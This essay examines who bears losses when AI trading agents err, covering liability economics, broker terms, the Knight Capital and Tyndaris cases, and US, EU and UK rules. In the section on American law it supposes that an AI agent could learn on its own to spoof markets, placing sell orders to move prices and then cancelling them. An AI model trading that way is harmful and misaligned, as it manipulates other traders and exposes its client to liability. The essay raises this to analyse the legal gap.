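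## Who bears the loss when a system errs

Even a client who limits her system, monitors it and keeps a backup ready will sometimes lose money when the system errs. Who bears that loss affects how many errors happen. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should generally fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents, and no others.

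American judges use a similar comparison to decide whether somebody was careless. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent if

$$B<PL$$

where $B$ is the burden of a precaution, $P$ the probability of the accident and $L$ the loss. If the precaution only makes the accident less likely, $P$ should be the reduction in probability.

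### A check that nobody makes

Suppose a system has a 1% chance each year of an error that costs the client $10,000. For $20 a year, the provider can run a check that cuts the chance to 0.5%. The check reduces the expected loss by

$$(1\%-0.5\%)\times10{,}000=50$$

dollars, so it is clearly worth making. But the provider compares the $20 with its own saving, which depends on how much of the loss it would have to pay.

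| Provider pays | Saving from the check | Net gain to provider | Does it check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | −$20 | No |
| Up to $3,000 | $15 | −$5 | No |
| The whole $10,000 | $50 | $30 | Yes |

The check pays for itself only if the provider's liability cap exceeds $4,000. With a lower cap, the client might get some money back after an error, but the cap does not make the error less likely.

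If the client could see the check, it would matter much less who was liable. She might pay $35 more a year for a system that included it, and both sides would be $15 better off. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people who can bargain freely and at no cost will agree on the efficient precaution, whoever the law holds liable. But here the client can't tell whether the provider made the check or simply kept her $35, so she won't pay for it.

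A provider with too little money to pay a claim in full behaves like one with a liability cap. Steven Shavell described this in his 1986 paper "The Judgment Proof Problem". If a start-up has only $3,000 to pay a claim, making the check reduces its expected liability by the same $15, so it skips the check. Compulsory insurance is one remedy, provided the insurer can observe whether a firm makes its checks and charge more if it doesn't.

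Software has no money, so damages against a program would neither compensate the client nor deter the program. If the law made the program a legal person and its developer put $10,000 in an account in its name, the first victim could collect, but the program would behave differently only if somebody had built it to protect the balance. The developer would have the reason to prevent the next error, because it would have to refill the account. Courts can already hold the developer liable without making the program a legal person.

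Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, warn that legal personhood for AI systems could shield companies from liability and so erode accountability. After Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer he could get a discount, the airline tried to avoid liability by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages.

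### What clients agree to

Retail brokers' terms mostly match the first row of the table. Finder compared the disclosures of five platforms and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

Robinhood's customers "assume all risk" for the orders their agents place and for what outside AI companies do with their data. Once the data leaves Robinhood, the AI company's terms govern it. *Agents at the Gate* (LexBlog, 2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, reads the risk clause as suggesting that the user also answers for any laws the agent breaks. Robinhood can't settle that by contract, though, because regulators aren't parties to the contract. After an error, Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did, according to Finder.

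Public, by contrast, is a broker that supplies the AI itself. The client types an instruction, which the AI turns into one or more confirmation screens that she must review and confirm. Her "Agent" then runs without further approval or advance notice. An early announcement, carried in FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, promised that the Agent "only ever does what you tell it to do". Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement* does not promise that the service will work as intended.

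Under the agreement, Public accepts no liability for damage related to "Content", which includes the client's instructions and the AI's interpretations of them. Misreading an instruction, the AI's most distinctive error, therefore seems to leave the client with no compensation. For other direct damage, Public owes at most what the client paid for the service in the previous 12 months. That cap is zero if the service is free. At a hypothetical $10 a month, it is $120, and the check in the example would save Public 60 cents.

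The client also agrees to indemnify Public, covering its losses and legal fees if her use of the service leads to a claim against it. She also bears the risk of bad market data, such as a faulty price feed that triggers a sale, although only Public can choose and test its data suppliers.

SoFi bought the trading platform Composer and relaunched it in June 2026. SoFi (2026) contrasts Composer with agentic trading because AI helps the client write a strategy, which fixed rules then execute. She can read the rules and test them on past prices, so she is better able to find an error before it costs her money. That makes it more reasonable for her to bear the loss from some errors. But a version of Composer's *Terms of Service* from before the sale excludes both direct and indirect damages, expressly including trading losses. Even a client whose rules were perfect would apparently have no claim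 if Composer's software executed them wrongly.

Some of these clauses may be unenforceable. Public's limits apply only as far as the law allows, and Composer accepts that some states forbid such exclusions. American securities law also voids agreements to waive its protections, and FINRA forbids its members to restrict what arbitrators may award to a customer. However, a client who reads that she is "solely responsible" may never learn that she has a claim.

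Coinbase takes a similar position on outside software. Its agreement for people who reach their accounts through another company's app, updated in July (Coinbase, 2026), makes that company the client's agent, not Coinbase's. The client is responsible for everything that happens in the account. If she withdraws the company's permission and its software fails to pass that on, Coinbase isn't liable. The agreement doesn't mention AI, but the same logic would fit a company that connects a model to an account.

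The clause uses "agent" in the legal sense to mean the company, which can be a party to a contract and has assets to lose. This is sensible, but it helps the client only if the company accepts liability in its own contract with her.

### What registration changes

Coinbase also runs Coinbase Advisor, a service that uses a language model to recommend investments and needs the client's approval for every action. DIGIT explains that the registered investment adviser is the company behind the service, Coinbase Advisors, not the model.

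In Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026), a summary that advisers must give retail clients, the company acknowledges that it must act in the client's best interest and not put its own first. It will periodically review the model's outputs, but it won't monitor the client's account, and only she can act on the advice. It charges no advisory fee and may instead share the revenue its affiliates earn from her trades. It discloses that this gives it a reason to encourage her to use those affiliates.

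Suppose a system tells a retiree to put 80% of her savings in one cryptocurrency, she follows the advice, and the price halves. If the advice came from a registered adviser, the recommendation may have breached the firm's duty, even though she placed the order. On Public, the strategy counts as her own. Had the recommendation been sensible and the market fallen, she would bear the loss in both cases. Registration makes a firm responsible for the care and loyalty behind its advice, but doesn't guarantee the result.

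The duty is also hard for a client to enforce. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that clients can't sue for damages under the federal Advisers Act. They can ask a court to cancel the contract and order a refund of what they paid, which is worth little if the advice was free. To recover her losses, a client needs a claim under state law, such as negligence or breach of fiduciary duty, or has to rely on the SEC to get money back for her.

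The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) doesn't compensate clients for trades they never intended either. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, including $250,000 in cash, when a broker fails and assets are missing, but Finder notes that it doesn't cover bad advice or a fall in an investment's value.

### Why not make the provider pay?

Brokers have reasonable arguments for leaving losses with clients. One is that clients choose whether to connect a language model to a brokerage account, and a client who understands the risk may prefer a cheap service without protection, just as people decline insurance on a parcel.

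Full liability would also raise fees. In the example, the provider would have to recover $70, which covers $20 for the check and an average of $50 in payments. On the average Robinhood agentic account, which holds about $1,700, a check that cut the chance of losing everything by half a percentage point would save only $8.50, less than the $20 it costs.

Clients can also be careless. If the provider refunded every error, a client would have less reason to write a clear mandate, and a dishonest one could call any losing trade an error. Suppose writing clear instructions takes $10 worth of the client's time and reduces the chance of the $10,000 error by 0.2 percentage points, whether or not the provider makes its check. This lowers the expected loss by $20, so she should write them. The next table compares three rules by the total cost of precautions and expected losses.

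| Rule | Provider checks | Client writes clearly | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client bears every error | No | Yes | $90 |
| Provider refunds every error | Yes | No | $70 |
| Provider refunds errors only if it skipped the check | Yes | Yes | $60 |

Under the last rule, negligence, the provider makes the check because it then owes nothing, and the client takes care because she bears any remaining losses. The rule resolves the objection about careless clients without making them bear every loss.

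The argument from cost is weaker for checks that serve many clients at once. A $100,000 test of software that runs 150,000 accounts costs 67 cents per account. If the test prevented $8.50 in losses per account, it would prevent almost $1.3 million in total. Most testing of trading software serves many clients at once, and only the provider can do it.

A client can't choose a better-tested system if all of them look the same to her, or better terms if every platform puts the risk on her. A broker could offer two prices, with and without a refund for trades that plainly break the client's instructions. Clients would also get some idea from the price difference of how often the broker expects such trades.

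Proving negligence requires finding out whether the provider made the check. Its records would often show that, but a client has to bring a claim to get them. Coinbase's agreement for third-party apps requires arbitration and waives class actions, in which many people sue together. If a fault costs 150,000 clients $50 each, they lose $7.5 million in total, but hardly any of them will hire a lawyer to recover $50.

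### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, had a strong financial reason to check its software, because it would bear the losses from errors. In 2012, a software error cost it over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC described what happened in a 2013 order against Knight's brokerage arm, which settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new program for retail orders on 1 August, and Knight had written code to take part. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers that split up large orders. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second check.

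The new code reused a flag, a marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already bought or sold, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. When flagged orders reached the eighth server that morning, Power Peg kept sending orders to the market because it could no longer detect that the flagged orders were complete.

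Staff looking for the cause then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers began running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse. In trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made over four million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of other shares.

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers that trade directly on exchanges to have controls that stop erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the last point before orders left the firm. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. Knight relied on a person watching a screen and had no clear instructions for staff in a serious failure. It paid a $12 million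 penalty, the first under the rule.

The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight bore nearly the whole loss. Its shares fell by about three quarters in two days, and investors who rescued it with $400 million received most of the company. Its other shareholders bore much of the cost, though they had no way to inspect its servers. Knight's unwanted positions were also worth several times its market value of roughly $1 billion. If prices had moved much further before it could sell, Knight might have been unable to cover the loss, and its creditors and trading partners might have borne some of it.

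Knight's case shows why full liability may not be enough. A second check of the eighth server would have taken minutes, but a firm weighs a check against the risk it believes it is running. If the provider in the earlier example had thought that the chance of an error was 0.1% and that the check would halve it, it would have expected to save only $5 and would have skipped the check despite being liable for the whole loss. Regulators can require the check directly, which is useful when firms underestimate a risk or couldn't pay for the damage. The market access rule required such checks, but the SEC found Knight's breaches only after the loss.

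### Tyndaris v VWM

A London dispute nearly tested whether a client can recover losses on an account run by AI. From late 2017, the investment firm Tyndaris used a system called K1 to manage money for Samathur Li Kin-Kan, a Hong Kong investor. K1 analysed news and social media to gauge investors' mood, predicted the direction of American stock futures and sent its trades to a broker. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Li supplied $250 million of the plan's $2.5 billion and borrowed the rest.

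By February 2018 K1 was regularly losing money, including over $20 million in one day. Li's company, VWM, stopped the trading. Tyndaris sued VWM for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do. Tyndaris denied this and said it had never guaranteed a profit.

The parties apparently settled before trial, so the case produced no ruling on who bears a loss that an AI system causes. VWM had based its claim largely on what a person told Li about K1, and a court can judge such a statement without working out why a model made a particular trade. The SEC's cases over false claims about AI were relatively easy to prove for the same reason.

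The size of the loss would have been poor evidence of a fault. If K1 had the full $2.5 billion invested, the $20 million loss was 0.8% of that, an ordinary daily move for stock futures. Because Li had borrowed so much, the same loss was 8% of his own money.

This route would be harder for a retail client, who usually has only an advertisement and several pages of disclaimers, with no salesperson's promises to rely on.

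### What American law requires

Who is responsible under American law depends heavily on each company's role. An investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty. Under Regulation Best Interest, a 2020 rule, a broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when it makes a recommendation. A broker that only carries out orders has narrower duties, such as seeking good prices and supervising its business.

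This explains why brokers insist that they don't recommend anything. Composer Securities' *Customer Relationship Summary (Form CRS)* (2025) states that the firm gives no recommendations and normally doesn't monitor accounts. Yet SoFi advertises that the platform guides users step by step to a strategy and offers more than 2,000 built by other members. If the AI suggests one of those to a particular client, it would be fairly hard to explain why that isn't a recommendation.

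It is unsettled who would count as the adviser when advice comes from an outside agent. LexBlog lists the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it and the firm that licenses it as candidates, and predicts that the SEC will decide case by case through enforcement. The Advisers Act excludes genuine publishers from its definition of an adviser, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to newsletters whose advice wasn't tailored to any reader. The exclusion seems unlikely to cover a model that reads one client's holdings and tells her what to sell. The definition of a broker is also broad, but it is unclear whether it covers a company that builds the connection software uses to place orders.

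Rules against market manipulation are also hard to apply because they generally require intent or recklessness. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone trades with it. An agent could learn, without being asked to, that large sell orders push the price down and that it can cancel them in time. In *Quoine v B2C2* the Singapore court looked to the programmer's knowledge, but here no programmer wrote the tactic. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures trading, reminded firms in December 2024 that its rules apply to AI, but did not explain whose intent counts. A client who watched her agent place and cancel such orders for a week and left it running might well be reckless.

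In June 2026, seven members of Congress sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions about agentic trading, which the Office of Representative Foster published. They asked what liability AI developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors, and whether any broker or developer had received formal approval before launching. They also asked whether the SEC had required spending limits, transaction logs or a process for customer disputes, and whether Congress needed to change the law. The deadline for answers was 31 July, and Finder knew of no public reply by late August.

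Under its 2027 priorities, the SEC will compare firms' controls with their promises. Examiners will also review how firms monitor AI in their trading and in their compliance with Regulation Best Interest, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Division Of Examinations Announces Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026). For brokers' recommendations in general, they will check whether firms considered costs and reasonable alternatives. The SEC now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", but the legal standards are the same, as National Law Review points out.

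An SEC examination doesn't compensate clients. But National Law Review warns firms that documents they produce for examiners may later become evidence in lawsuits, which could help with the main weakness of negligence claims. A deficiency letter might show that a firm had skipped a check long before any client could have known.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument would probably fail under this statute. The law creates no new liability and leaves other defences available, such as that the harm was unforeseeable or that the client was partly to blame. A broker can still point to the terms the client accepted. Because the law also covers users, a client whose agent harms another trader can't use the autonomy defence either.

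### Automated advice in the EU and the UK

Under a 2017 EU regulation, using an automated system to give investment advice or manage portfolios doesn't reduce a firm's responsibility for assessing whether the investments suit the client. The European Securities and Markets Authority applied the same principle to AI in May 2024, reminding firms that their management is responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

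The UK kept the EU's rule on automated advice after Brexit. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also forbids firms to exclude or restrict their liability to clients under its rules, so a British adviser could not use a clause like Composer's to avoid that liability. A private client can sue for losses caused by a breach of many FCA rules, or complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The ombudsman can order compensation, which makes it a much more practical route than arbitration for small claims. Since 2023 firms must also avoid causing retail customers foreseeable harm. Customers can't sue over that duty alone, but the ombudsman can take it into account.

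These protections are weaker when the client directs her own account. For complex products such as options, a firm that gives no advice still has to ask whether the client knows enough to understand the risks. That test is designed for clients who choose their own trades. A client could pass it and then let an agent that the firm has never assessed choose the trades, or fail it even though her agent understands options far better than she does.

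Newer EU laws on AI don't fill this gap. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not investment advice or trading. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its producer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as losses from a bad trade. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

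### Whether existing law is enough

Desai and Riedl think existing law and technical controls can cope if developers keep improving how well models follow their users' interests. They use agency law as a list of harms, such as exceeding authority or acting disloyally, and look for engineering that prevents each one. They would not apply agency law directly to software.

Desai and Riedl use the API as their example of limiting an agent's authority, because the program that receives a request can accept or reject it. A human broker can exceed his authority and be sued afterwards, whereas Robinhood's server should refuse any order outside the agentic account, whatever the model's reason for sending it. They call such controls arguably stronger than legal discipline. For trading they are probably right, since a refused order leaves the client with no loss to sue over.

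An interface is less useful against bad orders that are within its limits. For those, Desai and Riedl rely on value alignment, or training a model to act as people want. They want this training to cover conflicts of interest and the duty of loyalty. They would also have agents explain their actions so that users can correct or prevent mistakes. That is better suited to online shopping, where a buyer can often return a purchase, than to trading.

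Desai and Riedl describe this use of agency law as "soft law", which creates expectations that governments don't directly enforce. Some researchers propose a stricter duty of loyalty for AI companies, which would be enforceable but would need new legislation. Without enforcement or liability, it isn't clear why a developer would pay for better alignment in trading, because clients can't see this work and, like the $20 check, it mainly prevents losses that they bear. Developers do have other reasons to do it, such as protecting their reputations and satisfying business customers who test models before buying.

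In another reported case, a businessman used AI to advertise and sell his products. When the software quoted customers the wrong prices, he honoured them, and he kept testing it to prevent more errors. He paid for each mistake himself, so the tests saved him money. A broker saves much less by testing for misread instructions if its clients bear the cost of them.
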